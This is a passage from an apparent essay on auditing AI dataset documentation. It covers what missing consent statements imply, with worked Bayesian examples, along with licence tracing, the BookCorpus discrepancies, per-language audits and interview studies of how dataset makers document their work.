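Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise image similarities, divided by the number of images. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and equals the number of images if no two are at all similar. FHIBE scores 69.6, compared with 41.9 for CCv2 and between 86.2 and 151.2 for three datasets collected without consent. So FHIBE is visually diverse for a consent-based dataset but less so than those built from online material, a difference that would be lost if a coder recorded only "yes" for diversity.

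TEDI comes from the same company as FHIBE. All five of TEDI's authors worked on FHIBE, as did all four of the diversity study's authors, and TEDI's lead author co-wrote FHIBE's datasheet. FHIBE would probably do very well on TEDI's questions, but this would be weak evidence that the questions identify good practice, because many of the same people chose the questions, designed the collection and wrote the answers.

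### Good writing and good practice

If a team can earn a "yes" just by writing a statement, indicators may reward good documentation over good conduct. For example, a university laboratory might explain its study to 50 speakers in person, pay them properly and, short of space, write one line about consent. A company might rush thousands of people through a form and then publish a polished datasheet that covers all nine of TEDI's consent questions. The company would score nine and the laboratory one.

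Some teams do have less room and less money for documentation. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, the dataset was the main contribution of only 40 of the 135 papers. The others also had to present a model, a task or a method. Few university laboratories could afford to match FHIBE, whose images cost nearly $308,500 and whose quality checks, legal services and data platform cost about $450,000 more.

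Indicators can also penalise teams for disclosing problems. Xiang and colleagues were able to report 14 doubtful participants because they looked for them. A team that never looked would have a cleaner document, and an auditor who marked FHIBE down for reporting them would give the next team a reason not to look.

Hutiri and colleagues reply that judging a dataset requires transparency. The laboratory may have behaved well, but an outsider who has only its paper can't distinguish it from one that asked nobody. The remedy also takes fairly little effort, since a team that already has a consent form can publish a blank copy. Specific claims also carry some risk for a dishonest team, because a board can deny having issued a study number and a worker can dispute an hourly rate.

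Assessors need disclosure to judge a dataset, unless they can interview the workers. That is a good reason to ask the questions, but a poor reason to rank datasets by the number of "yes" answers, because more disclosure doesn't necessarily mean better practice. Hutiri and colleagues nevertheless offer their indicators as evidence on "what makes one dataset more ethical than another dataset". To answer that, someone has to read and judge the material behind the "yes" answers.

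Auditors can show the difference by counting each meaning separately. They might report that 20 of 100 datasets mention consent, five publish the consent form, and three of those forms cover AI training. Few readers would then mistake the 20 for the number of datasets with valid consent.

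## What a missing statement shows

If the documentation for 20 of 100 datasets mentions consent, an auditor cannot conclude that the other 80 lack consent, because a statement can be missing for four reasons.

| Reason for the silence | Example |
|---|---|
| The makers did not do it | They downloaded videos without asking anyone |
| They did it but left it out | Every speaker signed a form that the paper doesn't mention |
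| The question does not apply | The recordings are of birdsong |
| They reported it somewhere else | The consent form is in a supplement that the auditor did not open |

In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019) coded papers that use human-labelled data. One paper gave a figure for how well its annotators agreed, which could only have been calculated if several people had labelled the same items. But the paper never stated that they had, so the coders entered "no information" on that question.

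Information is also often in an unexpected place. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, looked for licences in 238 dataset papers. The licence was in the appendix or supplementary material for 160 papers, in the main text for 54, and on the hosting site for 16. Some authors gave it more than once. A reader of only the main text would have found no licence for more than three quarters of the papers.

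Even "not applicable" can be hard to establish. If a paper doesn't explain who labelled the data, a coder can't tell whether the questions about crowdworkers' pay apply.

### How far silence should change an auditor's mind

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the makers of 30% of datasets obtained consent, 60% of those makers say so in their documents, and 2% of the other makers wrongly say so. For 1,000 datasets, the counts are:

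| | Mention | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| No consent | 14 | 686 | 700 |
| Total | 194 | 806 | 1,000 |

Of the 194 datasets with a mention, 180 have consent, so a mention raises the probability from 30% to about 93%. Of the 806 without one, 120 have consent, so a missing mention lowers the probability to about 15%, which is half the starting figure but still well above zero.

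The general formula for silence is

P(consent | silence) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

where p is the share of datasets with consent, r is the reporting rate (the share of makers with consent who say so), and f is the share of makers without consent who wrongly claim it. With p at 30% and f at 2%, the reporting rate has this effect:

| Reporting rate | Probability of consent after a mention | Probability of consent after silence |
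|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 28% |
| 30% | 87% | 23% |
| 60% | 93% | 15% |
| 90% | 95% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.4% |

Silence about consent is strong evidence that a dataset's makers didn't obtain it only if makers who do obtain consent almost always report it. The argument that "makers who had obtained consent would have said so" assumes this reporting rate is near 100%. If the rate is only 10%, silence is very weak evidence, lowering a 30% probability of consent only to 28%.

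The starting probability matters just as much. Suppose the reporting rate is 60% again, but the auditor knows how the makers collected the data. If 90% of laboratory recordings have consent, one whose documentation doesn't mention consent still has a 79% chance of having it, compared with 0.8% for a scraped dataset if only 2% of those have consent. TEDI's coders found almost nothing on consent for scraped datasets, and an auditor can reasonably conclude that hardly any of the makers asked for it, though mostly because of how scraping works and only a little because the statements are missing.

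For some questions, a missing statement can't mean that there was nothing to report. Every dataset was collected over some period, yet fewer than a quarter of the papers in the *CroissantMiner* benchmark give it. Workers on crowdsourcing platforms are also normally paid, so when a paper doesn't mention pay, the missing fact is the amount.

### How often documents are silent

The most detailed counts cover papers and datasets from roughly 2013 to 2023, so they describe past habits. Geiger and colleagues coded 164 papers on classifying Twitter posts, most of them from a preprint server, and 74 of them used new human labels. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with 200 papers from across the sciences and humanities, 45 of which had new human labels.

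| Missing information | 74 papers on Twitter data | 45 papers across disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Who the labellers were | 24% | 42% |
| How many there were | 45% | 64% |
| What instructions they had | 47% | 49% |
| Whether several people labelled the same items | 46% | 69% |
| How the authors trained them | 85% | 84% |

Information on pay was even scarcer. In the first study, 11 papers used crowdworkers and none mentioned what the workers were paid. In the second, 31 of the 45 papers did not report compensation. Ten of the other 14 counted as reporting it only because the labellers were among the paper's authors.

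Geiger and colleagues sometimes infer what authors did from what their papers leave out. Only three of the Twitter papers stated that each item had a single labeller, but the researchers think it quite likely that authors who didn't give the number also used only one. This is a sensible guess, despite the counterexample the researchers found. Using several labellers costs more and makes a paper more convincing, so authors who did it have good reason to mention it, and most probably do. The same argument doesn't work for written instructions, because few authors would think of them as a selling point.

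Coders also sometimes record a statement as missing because they overlooked it. At least four people read each paper in the second study, and when they disagreed, it was usually because one had found something the others had missed. An audit with a single coder would therefore record too many statements as missing.

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) examines papers whose authors collected data from crowdworkers. It compares AI papers with psychology papers and papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers.

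| Venue | Papers | Mention ethics review | Mention pay | Mention consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, an AI conference, 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

The gap between AI and psychology is partly due to what the workers did. In 95% of the psychology papers, the researchers were studying the workers' own behaviour, compared with 15% of the NeurIPS papers. Most of the other NeurIPS papers had workers judge a model's output. Ten of the 22 behavioural studies at NeurIPS mention consent, compared with 2 of the other 121 papers. Many AI researchers may have thought that someone who rates machine-written sentences is not a research subject, and US rules leave this unclear. But this doesn't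 explain the whole gap, because 74% of the behavioural papers in psychology mention consent, compared with 45% at NeurIPS.

A change in the NeurIPS rules provides rare evidence about the reporting rate. In 2021 the conference introduced a checklist that asked authors for the estimated hourly wage and the total they had spent on participants. The share of crowdwork papers with information on pay rose from 12% in 2020 (4 of 34) to 54% in 2021 (26 of 48). Researchers were already paying crowdworkers before the checklist, so most of the earlier papers that didn't mention pay must have left out payments that were made. The checklist also asked about ethics approval "if applicable", but the share of papers with that information rose only from 18% to 19%. When authors don't mention ethics review even after being asked, it is more likely that they had none or thought they didn't need it. The samples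 are small, though, and the new information on pay doesn't show that the wages were decent.

The 8% figure for consent at NeurIPS is the share of papers that mention it, and the share whose authors obtained it could be slightly or much higher. If no paper claims consent falsely, the true share is 8% divided by the reporting rate. That gives 10% if authors who obtained consent report it 80% of the time, and 40% if they report it 20% of the time.

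Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. About 58% had a file for a dataset card, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of datasets had a card with any text. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

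These figures depend on what the auditor counts. Most datasets had no card, but datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads. A program identified the sections by matching the template's headings exactly, so it would have missed a discussion of bias under a different heading. Even in the 100 most popular cards, the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the text.

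Wu and colleagues read dataset papers from the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track for 2021 to 2023, where one might expect better documentation. Only 96 of the 238 papers (40%) discussed ethics, possible harms or broader impact. Of the 41 papers that used crowdworkers, 13 didn't name the platform, which makes it harder to check working conditions. Either 30 or 36 papers had no licence, depending on which of the review's two counts is right. The datasets range from medical images to action logs, so some of the 60% without an ethics discussion may have had little to discuss.

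Newer work suggests that missing statements are still common. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a large study of language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, reports that authors often leave out annotators' pay, demographics and training. Xu and colleagues also found no evidence on consent for most of the code-writing models they audited. The meaning of an omission may be changing, however, because NeurIPS's metadata form now has a prompt on crowdworkers' compensation. An author who leaves that field blank in 2026 has ignored a question that authors were not asked in 2018.

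A statement may also be missing for only part of a dataset. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) examines ethics reporting in visualisation research, where one paper often describes several user studies. Its coders could answer "partial" when the authors seemed to report approval or consent for only some of the studies. Dataset audits need a similar category, because a team may have recorded some speakers in a laboratory and taken recordings of others from the internet, but reported consent only for the first group.

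### Why makers leave things out

Authors mostly report what their field expects. ICLR had no research-ethics requirements until 2021, and only one of the 24 crowdwork papers at NeurIPS in 2018 mentioned pay. Leaving out pay was normal that year, so the omission is weak evidence of how a particular team treated its workers.

Researchers in a field with settled methods might document them less. In their second study, Geiger and colleagues read papers on classifying land use from aerial photographs. Some gave excellent detail on the classification scheme but none on who had applied it. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that people who share a standard procedure may follow it more faithfully and mention it less often. If they are right, an auditor who compares fields by their documentation could rank them in the wrong order.

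Papers can also omit details for lack of space. Many of the Twitter papers that scored well spent a page or more on the labelling process, which is a lot of a short conference paper. In the second study, journal articles answered 53% of the applicable questions on average, compared with 31% for conference papers. Reviewers may also have asked authors to cut such details to make room for something else, and a frank account of a messy process gives reviewers more to criticise.

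A statement may also be missing because documentation takes work. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues' review of documentation tools cites an estimate of six to 24 hours to create a template for one type of form. Answering the datasheet's question about pay may require personnel records that another department holds or that nobody kept. Other questions call for ethical judgement, such as whether including certain perspectives would be harmful, but the people answering often have a technical background and no training in ethics. The review found that the designers of these forms rarely discuss this labour and tend to leave it to individuals rather than their institutions.

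Legal risk is harder to document because people who keep quiet for legal reasons seldom explain why. One team in Wu and colleagues' sample collected images from Flickr and other websites, couldn't identify all the copyright owners, and therefore released the dataset without a licence. They explained this in their paper, but another team with the same problem might write nothing, particularly now that developers face copyright lawsuits over training data. Some makers have better reasons for withholding details, such as protecting sensitive information in the original source.

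These causes affect the calculation differently. A page limit also keeps teams with good practices from reporting them, so it lowers the reporting rate and makes silence weaker evidence. Fear of criticism mainly discourages teams from admitting bad practices. In the invented example, makers without consent never admit it. If half of them did, fewer of the silent datasets would lack consent, and the probability of consent after silence would be 26% instead of 15%. Geiger and colleagues note that, in practice, authors rarely write that they did not do something.

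### Checking silence against the records

Medical researchers have tested whether safeguards that a paper does not report were also missing from the study. They can compare a clinical trial's published paper with its protocol, the detailed plan that the investigators write before they start. Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004) did this in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* for 56 trials by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, an American cancer research network.

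One safeguard they checked was allocation concealment, which means keeping the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, staff could steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour. All 56 trials had adequate concealment, but only 24 of the 58 papers about them (41%) reported it. An auditor who assumed that unreported concealment was missing would have wrongly failed the other 34 papers.

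Reporting rates within the same papers varied greatly by item. The investigators had calculated the required number of patients in 76% of the trials, but only 16% of the papers gave the calculation. Information on patients who dropped out appeared as often in the papers as in the group's own files, at 91%. An auditor therefore could not apply one reporting rate to every question, even for a single set of documents.

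These trials were unusually well run. Each protocol went through six phases of development and review, and the researchers themselves call the sample select. Two of the researchers also worked for the group. When nearly everyone follows a practice, an auditor can learn little from a missing statement about it, whatever the reporting rate.

A broader sample gave a much less reassuring result. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (Pildal, Chan and colleagues, 2005) examined 102 published trials with protocols approved by ethics committees in Copenhagen in 1994 and 1995. The publications were unclear about concealment in 96 trials. Of the protocols for those 96, only 15 (16%) showed adequate concealment, one showed inadequate concealment, and 80 were also unclear. With looser criteria, 83 trials were unclear in publication, and the protocols showed adequate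 concealment for 33 of them (40%). These percentages may be too low, because investigators may have concealed allocation adequately even when the protocol was unclear. But they make it hard to assume that a safeguard was usually in place when a publication doesn't mention it.

Asking the investigators produced even more varied results. Pildal and colleagues describe a telephone survey in which investigators reported adequate concealment for 54 of 56 trials with unclear publications. In another, the figure was 11 of 47. Differences in the criteria, the age of the trials and the wording of the questions may all have contributed. People may also be reluctant to admit a lapse. In two other surveys, 86% and 80% of investigators denied leaving outcomes out of their publications, although their protocols contained evidence that they had.

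Dataset auditors could run the same kind of test with ethics applications, blank consent forms and payment records from crowdsourcing platforms. They wouldn't need these for every dataset. If 50 teams shared these records and 30 had obtained consent, the auditors could count how many of the 30 had said so in their papers. That would give them a measured reporting rate to replace the invented 60%, although teams willing to share their records may also report consent more often.

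### When silence should earn no credit

A stricter approach gives makers no credit for any safeguard they didn't report. The makers know what they did, and they can usually fill the gap by adding a sentence or a blank form. If auditors assumed that unreported safeguards were in place, makers would have less reason to document anything. Soares and colleagues note that efforts to improve medical research through better reporting imply a similar rule, which treats unreported methods as unused.

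Some evidence also suggests that missing statements predict real problems. Pildal and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that trials with unclear or inadequate concealment exaggerate the effect of a treatment by 20–30% on average, compared with trials of the same treatments that report adequate concealment. The unclear reporting may simply accompany other weaknesses in the trial, but it is still a useful warning for someone deciding how far to trust the result.

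The strict rule suits decisions about whether to use a dataset. A company that needs recordings with documented consent can reject a dataset whose documentation doesn't mention consent, without deciding whether the speakers consented, because it needs evidence it can show a customer or a court. A conference can likewise require a statement on pay for acceptance. In both cases, the makers can supply what is missing.

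Assuming that a dataset lacks consent because its documentation doesn't mention consent is a poor way to estimate how many datasets have it, since the probability of consent could still be 15% or 79%. It is also an unfair basis for accusing a named team of misconduct. *Who Annotates in NLP?* does not treat missing reports as evidence that a practice was absent. It reports only overall trends, partly because its automated coding can misclassify individual papers. That is fair to the researchers, but a reader still can't infer a trend in practice from a trend in reporting without knowing the reporting rate.

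The strict rule, which gives no credit for missing information, makes comparisons between datasets risky if their makers answered different questions. In the study by Rondina and colleagues, information about missing values appeared for every dataset they checked on one repository and for none on another. Such gaps largely reflect the sites' own forms, so the rule would favor datasets published on sites that ask for the information. Older datasets are also at a disadvantage because their makers published before anyone asked for a datasheet and may no longer be around to add one.

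In a report, "we found no mention of consent in the paper, the datasheet or the website" is safer than "the speakers did not consent". The first wording shows readers where the auditor looked and lets the dataset's makers point to any document the auditor missed.

The auditor can also ask the makers, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did about the licence for DRIVE. In the invented example, a dataset whose documentation doesn't mention consent has a 15% chance of having it. Suppose that 80% of makers with consent would answer "yes" to an email asking about it, and 5% of those without it would wrongly answer "yes". A "yes" would then raise the probability to about 74%, and anything else, including no reply, would lower it to about 4%. The 5% is optimistic, given how many medical investigators denied leaving outcomes out. If half the makers without consent would answer "yes", that answer would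 raise the probability only to about 22%, so the auditor should also ask for a copy of the consent form.

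## Whether the documents are accurate

A statement can be false even if every coder reads it the same way. To check it, the auditor has to compare it with other evidence, such as the files, the source of the material or the account of someone who worked on the dataset. Several teams have made such comparisons, mostly for licences, file counts and the origin of texts, because outsiders can find evidence of these.

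### Licences traced to their origin

A licence is one of the easier statements to check, since the makers' own wording usually survives somewhere online. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets. These came from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on chosen examples. For each dataset, the researchers took four main steps:

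1. Gather every licence that GitHub, Hugging Face, PapersWithCode, the paper or the collection gives for the dataset.
2. Look for a licence that the makers themselves attached to the data. A licence for the accompanying code doesn't count, and a Hugging Face label counts only if the dataset's creator uploaded it.
3. Record the type of licence, or "unspecified" if there is none.
4. Sort the licences by what they permit, for instance commercial use or only academic use. If a dataset has several licences, the strictest decides.

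They then compared the results with the licences that three hosting and listing sites displayed.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | PapersWithCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence displayed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category as the traced licence | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

Only 31% of the datasets had no licence after tracing. The makers of 1,288 datasets had issued a licence, but Hugging Face displayed one, right or wrong, for only 394 of them (also 31%). Auditors need measured reporting rates like this to judge what missing information means. Here, a missing licence on a Hugging Face page was very weak evidence that the makers hadn't issued one. Newer datasets may be better, since Mahari and colleagues found no licence for only 12% of those from 2023, compared with 50–80% before 2022.

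The "too permissive" figures count missing licences as well as wrong ones. A dataset counts as too permissive if its makers forbade commercial use and the site displayed no licence. The published counts let readers exclude datasets with no displayed licence, which gives a better measure of how often a displayed licence was wrong.

| Site | Licences displayed | Matched the traced category | More permissive | Stricter |
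|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Hugging Face | 569 | 46% | 51% | 4% |
| PapersWithCode | 559 | 86% | 7% | 7% |

A displayed licence was fairly reliable on PapersWithCode but correct less than half the time on Hugging Face. These figures need some care because, for 164 of the 288 overly permissive labels on Hugging Face, the researchers found no licence from the makers. Those labels were unsupported, but nothing contradicted them. For the other 124, the makers had set stricter terms than the site displayed.

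Mahari and colleagues think many of these errors arose because contributors to the sites assumed that the licence for the code in a GitHub repository also covered the data. These errors are as easy to overlook as those GPT-3.5 made when it gave an article's licence instead of the dataset's.

The error rates depend partly on the researchers' decision to treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms account for about 12% of all the licences the researchers recorded, and it is disputed whether the terms bind people who didn't generate the output themselves. One curator's habit could also produce hundreds of identical errors, because five of the 44 collections supply roughly 1,700 of the 1,858 datasets.

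### Terms further up the chain

Even a correctly traced licence comes from the dataset's makers, who may have taken the material from a source with its own terms. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) therefore also recorded whether the terms of the websites that supplied the material, or of the models that generated it, restrict its use. They covered 3,916 public datasets, 3,717 of them text.

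| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction from a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content whose licence and source terms are inconsistent | 79% | 55% | 65% |
| Datasets with no licence documentation | 19% | 14% | 36% |

(Content means hours for speech and video, and tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for text.)

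Much of the conflict in speech and video comes from YouTube, which supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site, even for videos uploaded under a permissive licence. Restrictions on text often come from OpenAI or another company whose model generated the examples.

A team that puts a permissive licence on YouTube recordings hasn't necessarily stated anything false, but a reader who treats the licence as clearance for everything in the dataset is mistaken. A coder who enters "yes" for licensing makes that mistake easy to make. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether a court would enforce the source terms.

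The 99.8% for text can also include tokens from unrestricted sources, because one restricted source is enough for a whole dataset to count as restricted. The researchers measured content by volume, so a few enormous datasets can largely determine the result.

### BookCorpus and its description

A dataset's files can also contradict its makers' paper. BookCorpus is a collection of novels used in training Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT models. Its makers, at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in one short paragraph and six summary statistics. Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote its first datasheet in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. The makers had stopped offering the dataset for download, but Bandy and Vincent got the files from the makers' website through a security flaw, which they reported.

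| Original description | What the files contain |
|---|---|
| 11,038 books | 7,185 different books |
| Only books of more than 20,000 words | 655 files with fewer words, and 98 empty files |
| "Free books" | Many notices that forbid redistribution |
| 16 genres, including 2,865 romance novels | 2,880 files in the romance folder, about 26% of the total |

To find duplicates, Bandy and Vincent looked for repeated file names and then compared the texts with a program that lists every difference between two files. The copies were identical for all but five of the 2,930 repeated books. The files were in folders by genre, and those five books all had copies in more than one folder, so the dataset's makers had probably downloaded each book once for each of its genres. If so, 11,038 was a correct count of files, about 35% of which were extra copies.

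The statement about length may have been true of the books when they were selected but not of the files that ended up in the dataset. The books came from Smashwords, a self-publishing website that lets visitors filter for books of more than 20,000 words, and Bandy and Vincent think the dataset's makers probably used that filter. Many of the short files seem to have lost part of their text afterwards.

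The word "free" accurately described the price, but some of the books came with restrictions on redistribution. A notice that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appears 111 times in the files, and a similar one, which opens with a statement that the book is free, appears 109 times. Bandy and Vincent counted sentences, and the dataset contains many duplicates, so the number of distinct books with these notices is probably lower. They conclude that distributing BookCorpus violated the restrictions on many books, though they leave the exact nature of the violations to copyright experts. They also found that 406 of the 2,680 books they could match to a Smashwords listing in April 2021 were no longer free.

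They also criticise the genre mix. Romance makes up 26% of BookCorpus, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. The original description gave the number of romance novels, so readers could calculate their share of the total, but it included no comparison to show that the share was unusual. The comparison with Smashwords is rough because it uses the site's catalogue from about seven years later and leaves out the adult erotica that the site hides by default.

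Other developers may not have trained on these files. The dataset came in two forms, one file per book and two large files of sentences. The sentence files match the published word count of 984,846,357 exactly, but the separate books contain over 170 million fewer words. The makers may have removed some books later, which would explain the empty files. The duplicates are harder to explain away, because the total comes to exactly 11,038 books only if every copy is counted.

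The retrospective datasheet also contains a slip. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors wrote the books, by multiplying the number of books by the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords. But their calculation transposes two digits, using 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The correct number gives an estimate of about 3,210. The error doesn't affect their argument, but anyone who reuses the estimate will repeat it.

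### Checking one language at a time

BookCorpus's makers described a single collection in a single language. If a dataset covers 14 languages, a statement about the whole dataset may be wrong for the language an auditor cares about. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) therefore audited each language separately. They examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 21 resources concerned with hate speech, harassment and other harmful content. This gave 25 "slices", each consisting of one language within one resource.

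They filled in 31 fields for every slice, covering matters such as who wrote the text, who checked it, how many items it has and what licence applies. If another source could contradict an entry, they checked three places in order:

1. the paper's account of its methods and its tables for each language
2. the repository or dataset card
3. the released files, if there were any

When the paper and the release disagreed, they relied on the paper for how the makers produced the data and on the release for what a user could get. The checks led them to make four kinds of correction to their own first entries.

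| Kind of correction | First entry | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A dataset covers Hausa | The repository's list of languages doesn't include it |
| Origin | Native speakers wrote the text in two datasets | The makers wrote it in English and used machine translation |
| Release | The data is available as described | Part or all of it is missing |
| Credit | Experts wrote the material | Experts wrote only the English material that the makers started from |

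The paper or the repository had the right information about language, origin and credit, but the first entry had relied on a less precise description. An auditor can avoid these errors by reading the methods section instead of the abstract or somebody else's summary. The release errors are different because the paper itself describes data that a user can't get.

In the most extreme case, the repository for NaijaOffens, a dataset of offensive tweets in Nigerian languages, describes 17,150 annotated tweets in a data directory that doesn't exist. The paper for TukaBench, a set of test prompts in African languages, reports 986 Hausa items, but the release contains 300 because the makers hadn't uploaded two components. A coder who only checked that the links worked would have missed both problems, which Onuoha and colleagues found by opening the releases and counting.

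Good documentation of a whole dataset can hide a weak part, as it does in XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hateful and extreme speech from several countries. Its makers published a full data statement and recruited local fact-checkers as annotators, yet the annotators' agreement on the Kenyan slice was little better than chance, with a kappa of only 0.13. The makers reported and discussed this figure themselves. Onuoha and colleagues blame the annotators less than the categories, which required them to separate derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. That is plausible, though kappa can also be low because one category is rare. Someone who relied on the general description would expect far more reliable labels. Only six of the 25 slices came with an agreement figure for the language in question.

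UbuntuGuard, which has policies and dialogues in ten African languages, allows a cleaner comparison because its makers treated Hausa and Swahili alike. They scored the machine translations automatically and set 70 as the acceptable minimum. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37, but the makers released both. The Hausa dialogues scored 93.31, so the problem was confined to the Hausa policies. For each language, a single native speaker had checked 20 pairs of texts.

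Accurate statements can also mislead when combined. One Swahili resource reports 101,014 items, but its makers created it by merging three earlier collections. An auditor who added up the sizes of the Swahili datasets would count some tweets several times.

This audit has its own weaknesses. Only one annotator rated each slice, and the team discussed doubtful entries but didn't measure agreement between annotators. Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward, because they criticise other datasets for not reporting agreement. They also write that they dropped NaijaOffens from the corpus, but they still count it as one of the seven Hausa slices. They found resources by searching and following citations, so they have probably missed some. The missing parts of TukaBench may also appear at any time.

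### Tidy accounts of improvised work

All these errors were found by comparing a statement with other evidence. A document can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, if the dataset's makers describe an improvised process as though they had planned it. Researchers have had to learn about this by watching people make datasets or asking them about it afterwards.

For *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (2021), Miceli, Yang and colleagues spent several weeks at each of two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that collect and label images for clients. They also drew on 30 interviews with workers, managers and engineers.

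In one project, a client ordered photographs of faces from five ethnic groups: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The founder of the Bulgarian company collecting the photographs thought it "very debatable" whether five groups could cover people around the world, but workers followed the client's categories. A datasheet listing the five groups would be accurate, but its readers wouldn't learn that the client had chosen them to suit a product or that the founder had doubts. Miceli and colleagues found that staff mostly took such instructions for granted and so didn't record the reasoning behind them.

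Some of the information exists but stays inside the company. In Buenos Aires, a checker from outside the team corrects mistakes before the client notices them and records who was responsible. The company uses these records to measure its workers' performance, and an outside auditor would probably never see them. An analyst at the same company said that staff had each documented what they remembered or thought necessary, and that "we lost a lot of information like this". The analyst considered documentation a waste of money on short jobs, because it could take 20 of the 80 hours the client had paid for. Anyone who wrote a datasheet for such a job a year later would have to rely heavily on memory.

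For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who had made well-known datasets, mostly at universities and non-profit organisations. One interviewee, who had worked on a dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture, had wanted a balance of men and women. The team was short of time and money, so it kept the recordings it already had, in which men were over-represented. The dataset's documentation could give the correct numbers of men and women without revealing that the team had aimed for a balance.

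C4, a huge collection of web text, is a similar case. Its makers wanted to remove pornography and used a public list of obscene words unedited, because editing it would have meant applying their own beliefs about what was bad. One of them later called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" for that purpose. "We removed pages containing words on a published list" would be a true description, but most readers would imagine a more considered decision. The same person said that a dataset eventually becomes too large to audit, particularly by hand. Makers of such a dataset can report what they told the software to do but may have only a rough idea of the result.

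The interviews also suggest how dataset makers could wrongly report consent in good faith. A maker of YFCC, a large collection of photographs and videos, said the team could publish the material because people had marked it with a Creative Commons licence. Orr and Crawford conclude that makers confused the licence with consent, even though the makers recognised that uploaders rarely knew their material was used in machine learning. Such a team might well enter the licence under consent in a datasheet.

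Dataset makers also have a reason to leave out what went wrong. One told Orr and Crawford that reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reviews and reject it on those grounds. Orr and Crawford call the resulting concealment "peer-washing". The claim about reviewers is one researcher's impression, and nobody in the study compared the acceptance rates of frank and less frank papers, but many authors probably share the fear. Makers of later datasets then trust the earlier ones. A maker of TweetEval, which combines existing datasets, said the team hadn't checked them for bias because most had already been published.

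Both interview studies are better evidence of how documents come to mislead than of how often they do. Miceli and colleagues warn against generalising from the companies they studied, and they began the fieldwork with a different question. Orr and Crawford recruited interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and employees of private companies were reluctant to talk.

### Four kinds of error

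Most of the errors that outsiders found belong to four kinds, which call for different checks.

| Kind of error | Example | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| False when published | BookCorpus has 11,038 books | Count the files and compare them |
| Copied wrongly | A site displays the code's licence as the data's | Find the makers' own wording |
| Outdated | Every book in BookCorpus is free | Look at the date and check again |
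| True of the whole but not of a part | UbuntuGuard covers its ten languages comparably well | Ask about each part separately |

A copying error can mislead an auditor by looking like confirmation, for instance when a catalogue entry and a Croissant file both repeat the wrong licence from a repository page. The makers' original wording is better evidence than any number of pages that repeat it.

An outdated statement doesn't show that its writer was dishonest, but it can mislead an auditor as badly as a false one. Some old model cards, for example, have links that now lead to descriptions of newer models. A statement can also be premature. TukaBench's paper describes a release that didn't yet exist in full, and it will become accurate if the makers upload the rest.

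Judging a whole dataset by one of its parts can make it look worse than it is, as well as better. Longpre and colleagues found that many text collections contain a lot of material licensed by its creators for commercial use, but seldom indicate which parts. A cautious company might reject an entire collection because of a restriction that applies to only some of it.

Some true statements cause problems that don't fit any of the four kinds. A statement that YouTube recordings have a permissive licence is true, but the licence has a limited effect. A statement about C4's word list would be true but give the wrong impression. Checking either statement against the files would find no error, so the auditor has to ask what a reader is likely to conclude from it.

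### Why there is no general error rate

An auditor would like to know how often dataset documentation is wrong, and could then replace the assumed 90% for the truth of a statement with a measured figure. These studies can't supply one. Even for a single site and a single property, the answer depends on what counts as an error. All four of these figures describe Hugging Face's licence information for the same 1,858 datasets:

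- 65% differed from the traced category, including pages with no licence.
- 54% of the licences that the site displayed were in the wrong category.
- 27% were too permissive, again including some pages with no licence.
- 7% allowed commercial use although the makers had forbidden it.

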